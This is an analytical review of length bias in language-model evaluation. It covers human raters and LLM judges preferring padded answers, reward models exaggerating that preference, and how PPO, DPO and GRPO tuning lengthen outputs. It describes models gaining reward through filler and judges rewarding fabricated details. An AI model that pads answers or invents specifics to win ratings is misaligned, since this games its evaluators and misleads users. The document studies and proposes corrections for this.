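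A better experiment would vary length, information and stated effort independently. Each question would need four answers, with either four or eight useful points in either 150 or 300 words. Padding would bring the four-point answer up to 300 words. The experimenter would also tell raters that the model had spent either two seconds or ten minutes on the answer, choosing the time at random. After scoring the answer's quality, raters would rate how much effort it seemed to have taken, how much it covered, and how well its writer seemed to know the subject.

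Length and information need to be separated because they can have opposite effects. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding. Concrete elaboration was associated with more understanding, even after accounting for length. The tutor may have written more for students who were already confused, and the study recommends experiments that vary length and information separately.

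Stated effort is necessary because perceived effort is hard to interpret alone. Suppose padding raises quality scores by 0.5 points and perceived effort by 0.8, and that among people who read the same answer, each extra point of perceived effort goes with a quality score 0.25 points higher. Perceived effort then seems to account for 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 points, or 40% of padding's effect on quality scores. But people who like an answer for any reason may also say that it took effort, in which case 0.25 overestimates how much perceived effort raises the score.

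Randomly assigning the statement about working time gives a cleaner estimate. If the longer time raises perceived effort by 1.6 points and quality scores by 0.16, then each point of perceived effort raises quality scores by 0.1. Perceived effort would then account for 0.08 of the 0.5 points, or 16%. This assumes that the statement affects scores only through perceived effort, which could be wrong because ten minutes of work might also suggest a more capable model.

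Researchers could also tell some raters that a setting had fixed the answer's length before the model saw the question. Length would then no longer be evidence of effort or knowledge, but a longer answer would still have more room for useful points. If these raters still preferred padded answers, the likelier cause would be that they expected longer answers to cover more or that they were judging in a hurry. Giving some raters one minute and others unlimited time would help separate these two explanations.

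The experiment would have to be large. Padding raised the scores of peer reviews by 0.56 points, so a statement that halved the effect would reduce it by 0.28. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting that change four times out of five takes about 900 ratings for each combination of length and statement, or 3,600 for two lengths and two statements. The peer-review trial had 458 evaluators. Each rater could judge several answers, but raters who saw many padded ones would probably work out what the experiment was testing.

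## Length preference in model raters

A person who prefers a long answer may be giving credit for effort. A model that rates answers could do something similar, since it has learned from many texts in which people praise thorough work. But it could also prefer long answers without representing effort, if longer answers tended to be preferred in its training data.

### How a model comes to prefer length

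Suppose people chose the longer answer in 60 of 100 training pairs. A model can predict their choice from the content in 80 of those pairs, 48 of which the longer answer won. In the other 20, where the content doesn't help, guessing at random would get about 10 right, while always picking the longer answer would get 12. A model that learns to predict people's choices will therefore pick the longer answer in all 20, using length only as evidence of what a rater will choose. In total it picks the longer answer 68 times, compared with 60 for the people it imitates.

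Reward models learn in roughly this way, because developers fit them directly to raters' choices. An LLM judge's preferences could come from more sources, including its pretraining text, its own preference tuning, and the prompt. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) points out that common judging prompts list depth and level of detail among the things to consider, so a judge that favors the longer answer may be following its instructions.

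Developers can also tell a judge to ignore length, which they can't do with a reward model that only outputs a score. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), four judges compared answers to scientific questions, and adding such an instruction left 97% to 99% of their verdicts unchanged. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed 5% to 16% of them. Length may have had little influence on these judges to begin with, or it may have influenced them through a learned association that an instruction can't easily switch off, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

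### From repeated lists to fluent filler

The first tests of LLM judges used crude padding. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the reworded list before the original, so each answer made the same points twice. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer about 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time. The same year, Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters less often when the humans had chosen the shorter answer.

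Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used filler that is harder to spot. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers, each with a short version and a longer one meant to elaborate on it without adding new facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. For another 25 pairs, Soumik cut full answers averaging 485 words to about 40% of their length, so that the longer answer was more complete. Judges could pick either answer or call a tie.

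A judge that uses only length should pick the longer answer in both sets. A judge that uses content should also pick the complete answer over the truncated one, but it should call the expanded pairs ties or lean toward the shorter version. A judge that uses neither should show no preference between the expanded pairs and do no better than chance on the truncated ones. Picking the complete answer is therefore good evidence of judgment only when the judge doesn't also pick the padded answers.

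Each filler score below is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer version minus the share in which it picked the shorter one. With no ties, a score of 0.40 means the judge picked the longer version in 70% of pairs and the shorter one in 30%.

| Judge | Filler score, plain prompt | Filler score, step-by-step reasoning | Filler score, reasoning plus checklist | Complete answer chosen, plain prompt |
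|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favored filler, and GPT-4o was neutral. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned against filler and still chose the complete answer every time, so it came closest to judging by content. But its score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance, and its preference reversed under both of the other prompts.

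Reasoning step by step did not reduce any judge's preference for filler, and it greatly increased GPT-4o's. This is surprising, given how the crowd workers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose when they had to give reasons. A judge that writes out an analysis may find more to praise in a longer answer. The checklist also asked about completeness and depth of reasoning, which could favor elaboration.

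Soumik also measured how often the judges agreed with people on 400 comparisons from another dataset. Prompting Claude to reason and use a checklist, with each pair judged in both orders, raised its agreement from 58% to 69.5%. A developer choosing a prompt for its agreement with people would have picked this one, and ended up with a judge that had a stronger preference for filler. The people in that dataset may also have preferred longer responses.

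The test has some weaknesses. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the intended expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the answer counted as longer was the original. A single model wrote all the filler. Some elaboration can also make an answer clearer without adding facts, so a tie isn't always the right verdict.

### People and judges on the same answers

An LLM judge's preference for longer answers could match people's own. To test this, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had people and twelve LLM judges compare the same 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Both groups judged each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could call a tie on any of them. The human annotators also wrote a reason for each choice and averaged 12 minutes per pair.

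After an adjustment for ties, the model judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people chose it in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges favored length more than people did. The two exceptions were small models that often failed to give a usable verdict.

On overall quality, model judges favored the longer answer about as often as people did when the lengths differed by less than 25%. The difference was largest when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, with judges favoring the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. For the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, the size of the length gap made little difference.

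Length preference shows more clearly in cases where people called a tie but the judge did not. In those cases, the judges picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time overall, and between 65.9% and 69.9% of the time on each criterion. A judge with no preference for length, or for anything correlated with it, would pick the longer answer about half the time. If the judges treated length as a sign of coverage, we would expect them to favor long answers mainly on relevance, but they also rated them safer and more truthful. This looks more like a general good impression that affects every rating, much as padding raised every score in the peer-review trial.

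However, two answers that tied may still have differed in content. Different models wrote them, and the longer one may have had a small advantage that the annotator noticed but considered too minor to matter. Only one person labeled each pair before a second reviewed the work, so some ties may also be mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues note that length and content vary together in their data, so the figures can't isolate the effect of wordiness.

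The results also vary by language. When judges picked a winner between answers that people had rated as tied, they chose the longer one 79.4% of the time in Spanish but 53.6% in Yoruba. GPT-5 favored longer answers 4.4 points less than people did in English and 12.4 points more than people did in Spanish. The English answers mostly came from older models, so language may not be the cause.

Models and people can also disagree about very short texts. In *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), both rated what participants had said in research interviews. Of 40 cases in which the two disagreed most, 10 involved a brief reply such as "mm-hmm", which the models mostly scored lower than people did. The models may have been biased against short replies, or people may have been generous, since a reply of one or two words gives an interviewer little information. Language specific to a participant's culture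 or job was a more common problem, appearing in 19 of the 40 cases. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also reports length bias when models judge spoken conversations.

### Whether judges want length or information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges want information and prefer length only because longer answers usually contain more of it. They propose that the quality a judge sees in an answer depends on a sum:

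desirability + information mass

Desirability covers what makes an answer acceptable at any length, such as being correct, consistent and polite. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict from the question. Repeating a paragraph word for word adds almost nothing, because the copy can be predicted from the original.

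Hu and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge to compare altered answers with GPT-4's normal ones. Answers pasted three times over lost more than half of their comparisons, and long answers full of unrelated details lost too. But when the researchers asked for more detail, the answers won more often than normal ones, and concise answers won less often. A prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 70%.

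These results show that GPT-4 didn't simply count words. They are weaker evidence that it favored informative answers, because both kinds of bad long answer had other obvious faults. An answer that appears three times looks like a malfunction, and unrelated details make an answer less relevant. Neither is much like Soumik's filler, which stays on topic and reads smoothly.

Conditional entropy is also a doubtful measure of useful information. A reworded sentence is harder to predict than a copied one, so fluent padding can increase conditional entropy without telling the reader anything new. False statements can increase it too. Hu and colleagues' account is also hard to refute without a separate measure of desirability, because they can always explain a long answer's loss by saying it was less desirable.

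Zou and colleagues studied how vision-language models judge answers when the extra information is wrong. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park in a photograph. One answer correctly explains that the name isn't visible. The other gives a name and claims that it is carved on a bench. The judge picked the second answer, although when the same model was asked the question directly, it said that the name couldn't be determined from the photograph.

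Zou and colleagues use the term informativeness bias for a judge's tendency to favor the more informative answer. They define informativeness as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. They measure the bias as the judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer minus its accuracy when people preferred the less informative one. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time in the first case and 26.3% in the second, a gap of 59 points. The gap was 32.9 points when they used length instead of informativeness.

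The bias persisted among pairs of nearly equal length. GPT-4o's gap fell to 44.6 points, and three other judges still had gaps of 33 to 41 points. The judges also made little use of the images. Removing them lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%.

These figures may be unreliable because GPT-4o decided which answer in each pair was more informative, and the calculation treats every human choice as correct. Zou and colleagues also go further than their evidence when they conclude that informativeness bias is the root cause of length bias. They showed that a preference for informative answers persists when lengths are equal, but they did not show that the preference for length disappears when answers are equally informative. Soumik's expanded pairs come close to testing this, and several judges still preferred the longer version, although a judge might see elaboration without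 new facts as informative.

Preferring unsupported detail is a more serious problem than preferring filler. If a judge can see that a bench has no name on it but still rewards an answer that reports one, it removes a penalty that could otherwise discourage lengthening answers with invented details.

Some judges may barely check whether a long answer fits the question. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers still received high scores when paired with unrelated questions. This is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' test, in which GPT-4 disfavored answers with unrelated details. The results may differ because GPT-4 was shown a normal answer next to the bad one, which would have made the fault obvious.

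More information can also earn a higher score legitimately. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), researchers told two models to answer medical questions either concisely or in detail. The detailed answers were typically three to four times as long and scored higher. The researchers link the higher scores to longer answers having more chances to meet the scoring criteria. A grader with no preference for length could produce the same result.

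### The relation between length and reward

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a reward model on about 30,000 human comparisons. They then trained a small second model to predict the reward model's scores from an answer's token count alone. A token is a word or part of a word, and 100 tokens are about 75 English words.

Below 100 tokens, the predicted score rose with length in nearly a straight line. Between 100 and 200 it rose more slowly and less steadily. Above 200 tokens, length had no clear relation to the score. A model trained on these scores would therefore raise its score most by lengthening its shortest answers.

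Part of this curve probably reflects real differences in quality between short and long answers. The second model can only learn the typical score at each length, which includes those differences. Many answers under 30 words leave out something the user needed, and an answer that already covers the question gains less from another paragraph. The flat part of the curve is also uncertain, because long answers may have been too rare in the data to show a trend. The curve might flatten at a different point for a reward model trained on longer answers, such as the lawyers' documents.

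The reward model matched human choices 80% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer and 59% when they had preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs and the shorter one in 40%, and the rest were equal in length. Leaving out the equal pairs, people chose the longer answer 59% of the time, and these accuracies imply that the reward model chose it 64% of the time:

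0.59 × 0.80 + 0.41 × 0.41 ≈ 0.64

The first term covers the pairs in which the reward model correctly picked the longer answer, and the second covers those in which it wrongly did so. The reward model exaggerated people's preference for longer answers by about 5 points, much like the judges in *PRIMEAPE*. We would expect this from a model that falls back on length when it is unsure, but it could also happen if the training data contained a stronger preference for length than the test data.

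### Whether newer judges are less swayed by padding

Whether newer and stronger models resist padding better depends on the kind of padding and on the measure. In 2023, GPT-4 could reject most repeated lists while GPT-3.5 and Claude could not, so resistance to crude repetition improved. But two years later, three of Soumik's five judges favored smoother filler under every prompt in the table, and the other two favored it under some prompts. With the plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro favored filler more than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, despite being the stronger model.

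Newer model judges are closer to people in how much they favor length. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, favored length by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, compared with 3.7 for GPT-5 and 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models also differ in size and ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age. A judge with a small gap may still favor length as much as people do.

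Three judges appear in both studies, and the two measures rank them differently.

| Judge | Filler score, plain prompt (Soumik) | Longer answer chosen more often than by people (Mikhailov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 2.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 6.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 9.9 points |

Gemini 2.5 Pro chose between ordinary answers much as people did, but it favored filler almost as much as Llama did. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to choose answers without filler, but it chose longer ordinary answers more often than people did. Claude may have been responding to the extra content in those answers, or the difference may come from the two studies' prompts. Either way, a developer can't use a judge's agreement with people to infer how well it resists padding.

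The evidence on model judges from 2026 is weaker because it is correlational. Ansari and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing doctors and then rank all the answers to each question. An answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher out of eight, after adjusting for which model wrote it and where it appeared in the list. When the models ranked simulated conversations with patients, a doubling in length was associated with a gain of 1.7 to 3 places.

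These judges still favor longer answers, but the longer answers may have been better. The judges scored answers for completeness before ranking them, and there is no human ranking for comparison because doctors had not yet finished reviewing the answers. The judges could rank the same medical answers against versions rewritten at twice the length with no new content, which would show how much of the 1.31-place advantage comes from padding.

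## How preference tuning makes answers longer

The reward model that Zhao and colleagues trained favored longer answers only slightly more than people did. But tuning keeps moving a model toward higher-scoring answers until something stops it, so even a slight preference for length can double the length of its answers.

### From a slight preference to 200 extra tokens

Suppose a reward model adds w points for every token in an answer, and the lengths of a language model's answers follow a normal distribution with variance v. Tuning that raises the average length by d tokens earns w × d points. It also moves the model away from its starting point, which incurs a penalty of β × d² ÷ 2v, where β is the weight on the penalty. The reward grows in proportion to d and the penalty in proportion to its square, so the penalty eventually catches up. Training has nothing more to gain once one more token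 would add as much penalty as reward, and that happens when

rise in average length = wv ÷ β

With w at 0.002, a standard deviation of 100 tokens (a variance of 10,000) and β at 0.1, answers grow by 200 tokens on average and their spread stays the same. That increase is two standard deviations, so the average answer after tuning is longer than about 98% of the answers the model gave before.

Raters with this preference would seem to favor longer answers only slightly. An answer 100 tokens longer than the one it is compared with scores 0.2 points higher, which corresponds to winning 55% of the time. In random pairs of the model's original answers, the longer one would win about 56% of the time.

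The growth can also be estimated without knowing w or v, by dividing the average length gap between preferred and rejected answers by β. This works when the preference is slight, because the gap is then about wv tokens. In this example the gap is 20 tokens and β is 0.1, so tuning lengthens answers by about 200 tokens, ten times the gap.

A developer can't predict the growth in length from how accurately a reward model ranks answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. If two reward models rank every pair of answers identically but one spreads its scores twice as widely, tuning with that one will add 400 tokens where tuning with the other adds 200. The growth also depends on how much the original model's answers vary in length. If their standard deviation is 50 tokens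 instead of 100, the growth falls from 200 tokens to 50.

The formula is only a rough guide. Developers usually cap answer length, and a training run may end before reaching the balance point. The reward per token also changes with length. On the curve Zhao and colleagues measured, it was close to zero above 200 tokens, so growth should slow there.

### How much of the improvement was length

For years, researchers had seen answers lengthen after tuning and had mostly dismissed it as a quirk of the learning algorithm. Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the apparent improvement came from length, and most later work on the question builds on their study. They tuned versions of Llama 7B, a small open model from Meta, on three sets of preferences.

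In the first set, WebGPT, people compared long answers to open-ended questions. The second used upvotes from Stack Exchange. The third, RLCD, had a model write better and worse replies by changing its instructions, for example by asking for unhelpful ones. It labeled each reply according to the instructions that produced it, without using raters.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
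| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before tuning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after tuning | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate after tuning on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after tuning on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

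To find how much of the gain in reward was due to length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token ranges of length and compared the average reward in each group before and after tuning. Answers in a group are similar in length, so length can't explain much of a gain within it. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within groups.

The 98% is probably a little high. Few of the tuned WebGPT answers were as short as the original ones, so there was little to compare within each length group. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with three times the penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, and length still accounted for 85% of the gain. The lower share on Stack Exchange may also be partly an artifact, because those answers were already close to the maximum length.

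The reward models exaggerated raters' preference for longer answers even before tuning. WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet reward and length correlated at 0.72 among eight answers to the same question. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward models learned. Their predictions stayed uncertain on most pairs, and the confident ones, whether right or wrong, usually favored the longer answer. The models may have learned to rely on length from a fairly small number of easy pairs.

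For the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length. It rose with length up to a target (156 tokens for WebGPT) and fell beyond it. OpenAI models, standing in for human raters, then compared the tuned model's answers with those it gave before tuning. The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets.

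*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) goes too far in concluding from this that length is most of what this kind of training does for helpfulness. On WebGPT, the model tuned on length alone averaged 118 tokens, 18 more than before, and won 56% of its comparisons. When Singhal and colleagues instead took the longest of eight answers from the untuned model, the answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. The judges can't have been judging by length alone, so rewarding length must have changed the answers in other ways as well.

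Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty was responsible. Repetition is the easiest way to lengthen an answer, but repetitive text is improbable under the original model, so the penalty may have steered the tuned model toward fuller description. Without the penalty, the length-only reward produced 167 tokens and a win rate of 53%. Their explanation also fits the formula, which implies that tuning for length also changes anything that correlates with length in the model's original answers. If quality correlates with length at 0.2, increasing length by two standard deviations raises average quality by 0.4 standard deviations, provided the relation still holds for answers that long.

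The study's best evidence about cause comes from changing only the preference data. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at every length gap. On Stack Exchange, the correlation between reward and length nearly disappeared, and tuned answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148. The judges preferred the shorter answers to those from ordinary tuning 57% of the time. These results directly support the premise that training on ratings lengthens answers because longer answers get higher ratings.

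The same change had less effect on RLCD. Its reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length, and answers still grew from 59 tokens to 82. The longer replies may have had content that merited higher scores, or the reward model may have learned to favor length from the pairs that were easiest to learn. Answers can therefore get longer even when the preferences no longer favor length overall.

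### Growth past anything the raters saw

Direct preference optimization also makes answers longer, even though it has no separate reward model to exaggerate a preference. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* used conversations that Anthropic had asked people to rate. Preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. With β at 0.1, dividing the 3.9-token gap by β predicts growth of 39 tokens, or about 50% if the model's replies started near the length of those in the data. In the actual run, replies had almost doubled in length after training on a tenth of the data.

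Lower values of β gave longer replies, as the formula predicts. The extra length beyond that prediction seems to come from extrapolation beyond the rated replies. The method implies a reward for every reply, based on how much tuning has changed its probability. Among the rated replies, this reward had little or no relation to length. Among the tuned model's own replies, many of them far longer than those in the data, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward.

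This growth in length still starts from a preference in the ratings, even if only a slight one. But no rater had asked for replies that long or compared one with a shorter reply, so the ratings can't show that people wanted them.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the method's training objective is sensitive to length. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the same small proportional change to each token's probability moves the implied reward three times as far for a 300-token answer as for a 100-token one. Training can therefore separate the preferred answer from the rejected one most easily by changing the probability of the longer one. A corrected version of the method performed better and gave answers 10% to 40% shorter. The original objective still might not lengthen answers if raters had no preference about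 length, because long answers that raters rejected would also lose probability faster.

### Growth with no raters at all

Training can make answers longer even when the scoring doesn't favor length. The clearest example is an averaging step in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way of training models to reason. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program or reward model scores them. GRPO raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it. In the averaging step, it divides each adjustment by the number of tokens in the answer.

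Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing an answer's adjustment by its length teaches the model to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. Suppose two wrong answers each deserve an adjustment of −1. If one has 100 tokens, each token receives −0.01. If the other has 1,000 tokens, each receives only −0.001, so the model is discouraged less from giving the longer answer. Among correct answers, short ones gain the most per token.

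Liu and colleagues tested this by training a small model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer after accuracy had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, a corrected version without the division, length leveled off and wrong answers became much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, lists this correction as a standard repair.

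Later papers disagree somewhat about how much the division matters. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer answers than one trained only on right answers, which fits Liu and colleagues' account. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reran some of its experiments with the correction and found the same trends in performance. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the bias has little practical effect in GRPO because right and wrong answers roughly offset each other in any one step, but it is more pronounced in GSPO, a related method. The effect is probably largest on hard questions, because the model gets more of them wrong.

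The division could also affect preference tuning, since developers use GRPO with reward models too. Answers that score below average then take the place of wrong ones, so a long answer that raters dislike would be penalized less than a short one. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm. One of the five is TRL, the software library that Singhal and colleagues used for their PPO experiments.

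The software could therefore have caused some of the growth in those experiments. It is unlikely to have been the main cause, because training on the balanced Stack Exchange preferences with the same code produced shorter answers.

### Reasoning that earns its length

Liu and colleagues studied the reasoning a model writes before giving a final answer. When the reward depends only on whether that answer is correct, the reasoning gets no credit for looking thorough. A longer attempt scores higher only if the extra steps help, for instance by catching a mistake. Under Dr. GRPO too, answers grew while accuracy was improving, so some of the growth was probably useful.

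Longer reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy enough to justify the extra length. DatologyAI compared small models that answer questions about images. One of its own models averaged about 30 tokens per response and got 69.1% right, while Qwen3.5-4B, which reasons at length, averaged 1,284 tokens and got 70.4% right. Among models of about 2 billion parameters, the reasoning model beat the concise one on four of eight kinds of task, but at 4 billion the reasoning model did so on only one. Extra text that wasn't reasoning didn't improve accuracy on any of the eight. DatologyAI was testing its own method for training concise models, and its results for small models may not apply to the largest ones.

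Longer reasoning does not necessarily make the final answer longer. In tests by Borisov and colleagues, which counted only the text shown to the user, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 90 characters more than necessary with reasoning on and 87 with it off, a difference well within the margin of error. The argument about length as a signal concerns the final answer, since that is usually what a rater sees, and the total number of tokens could rise without changing that answer's length.

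### Whether newer models write more

Borisov and colleagues built YapBench to measure how much models write when a short answer is enough. It has 304 prompts of three kinds: vague or meaningless messages such as "help", factual questions with one short answer, and requests for a single line of code. For each kind, they took the median number of characters models wrote beyond a minimal sufficient answer, then averaged the three medians.

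| Model | Vague messages | Factual questions | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 82 | 51 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 56 | 154 | 2 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |

Of the 76 models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy, but newer models were not reliably wordier. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and excess length was only 0.21. Release date therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation, and a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in nine. On factual questions, GPT-5 was the briefest, with a median excess of 8.5 characters.

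GPT-5.2's excess length came mostly from its replies to vague messages, where the ideal reply is a short request for clarification. A long answer based on a guess at what the user wants could be padding, or it could save the user a second message. The benchmark counts it as excess in both cases.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has found much faster growth in output length on benchmark questions. DatologyAI reports Epoch's figures as showing that average output grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year among models that don't write out separate reasoning and about 5 a year among those that do. The models that write out their reasoning now produce about eight times as much text as those that don't.

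The two sets of results may be consistent. Benchmark questions are often hard, and even a model without a separate reasoning stage can write out its reasoning in the answer. YapBench's prompts don't require any reasoning. If output has grown quickly on hard questions and barely at all on trivial ones, much of the growth may be reasoning rather than padding. However, the two projects tested different models, so the comparison is rough.

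Neither trend can be traced to preference tuning, because models released in different years differ in size, training text and developer instructions as well as in their ratings. The causes are especially hard to separate for reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that around the time these models began producing reasoning tokens, developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. To isolate the effect of ratings, researchers need the same model before and after tuning, which Singhal and colleagues had for a small model from 2023. The YapBench scores cover models available around the end of 2025, and a developer that has since begun correcting for length could have reversed the trend in its own models.

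### Readers who discount and a reward model that can't

Longer answers needn't mislead a reader who knows how much longer they have become. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies senders who exaggerate to an audience in which some people take every message literally and others know the messages are exaggerated.

Suppose an analyst knows that a share is worth $100 and wants investors to value it at $105 on average. A quarter of the investors believe whatever the analyst writes, and the rest work out the true value. If the analyst publishes $120, the first group believes $120, the others infer $100, and the average is $105, so the analyst has no reason to go higher or lower. The analyst always adds $20, so anyone who understands the inflation can subtract it and recover the true value.

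The exaggeration depends on some investors believing the analyst, but it grows as fewer of them do. If only a tenth believed the analyst, the analyst would have to publish a figure of $150 to reach the same average. The result also requires no upper limit on what the analyst can report. With a limit, the highest values become indistinguishable, much as they do in Spence's model when readers stop at 1,000 words.

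Kartik and colleagues also consider senders whose penalty for lying rises ever more steeply with the size of the lie. These senders stop exaggerating at the point where a slightly bigger lie would add as much penalty as benefit. The penalty in preference tuning works the same way and stops the growth in length at wv ÷ β. A reader who knew that tuning had added 200 tokens to every answer could subtract them, so the formula alone doesn't support the premise that raters learn less from length as answers grow.

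Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model senders who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in how easily they can game the judgment. As the stakes rise, or as gaming gets easier, a sender's action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. The paper applies the idea to credit scores, school tests and web searches.

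With language models, the natural action corresponds to the length of a model's answers before tuning. Gaming ability corresponds to v ÷ β, which is how much a model's answers lengthen for each unit of reward per token. Suppose that natural length and growth at the current reward per token each have a standard deviation of 50 tokens across models, and that the two are unrelated. The squared correlation between final length and natural length is then 2,500 ÷ (2,500 + 2,500), or 0.5.

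| Reward per token | Standard deviation of growth | Squared correlation with natural length |
|---|---|---|
| Half the current level | 25 tokens | 0.8 |
| Current level | 50 tokens | 0.5 |
| Twice the current level | 100 tokens | 0.2 |

Raising the stakes can also have the opposite effect. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students in Brazil who took the same standardized test, either as a school accountability exam that mattered little to them or for admission to top universities. When admission was at stake, the gap between richer and poorer students widened, probably because richer students prepared more. Yet the scores predicted how students would do at university better than before. Preparation may have gone together with qualities that matter at university. Length could likewise become more informative if the models that grew most were also those with the most to say, which is the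 case of positive covariance in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*

In both of these models, at least some readers understand what senders are doing and interpret their messages accordingly. A reward model, by contrast, stays fixed while the language model trains against it. If tuning adds 200 tokens to every answer and changes nothing else, a reader who understands this gives no extra credit, but the reward model adds 0.4 points to each answer and the developer sees the score rise. Employers on Freelancer.com discounted tailored applications within a month of the AI tool's launch, but a reward model keeps adding those points until someone refits it.

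The fixed reward model is also worse than the credulous investors because training has no target score. The analyst wanted an average valuation of $105 and would have lost by overshooting it, whereas in training a higher score is always better. Only the penalty, a cap on length or a flattening reward will stop answers from getting longer.

Refitting the reward model on fresh ratings helps only if the raters have begun to discount length. If they still choose the longer answer 56% of the time, the new reward model will add the same 0.002 points per token as the old one. If the developer also starts the next round from the tuned model, the penalty for moving away from the starting model resets to zero, and another round can add another 200 tokens. After three rounds the average answer would be 600 tokens longer, even though the raters' preference for length had not grown stronger. Measuring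 the penalty from the original model in every round would hold the total increase at 200 tokens.

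## Correcting ratings for length, and what models do next

A reward model keeps rewarding length until someone changes it, so developers and benchmark operators have to estimate how much of a rating comes from length and subtract that part. Employers on Freelancer.com made a similar adjustment when they gave tailored proposals less weight.

### Subtracting length from a score

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge, usually a version of GPT-4, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Under the original scoring, asking a model to write more could raise its score. In 2024 Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto introduced a length-controlled version, which keeps the judge's verdicts and then corrects the score for length.

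The correction fits a logistic regression to the verdicts. In simplified form,

log odds of winning = model's strength + weight × length difference + effect of the instruction

The regression estimates the weight on length from how verdicts change with the gap in length. It then predicts each verdict with the length difference set to zero, and the average of these predictions is the length-controlled win rate. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons in which its answers run 100 words longer than the baseline's, which is log odds of about 0.41. If the weight is 0.3 per 100 words, subtracting it leaves 0.11, so the model would win about 53% at equal length.

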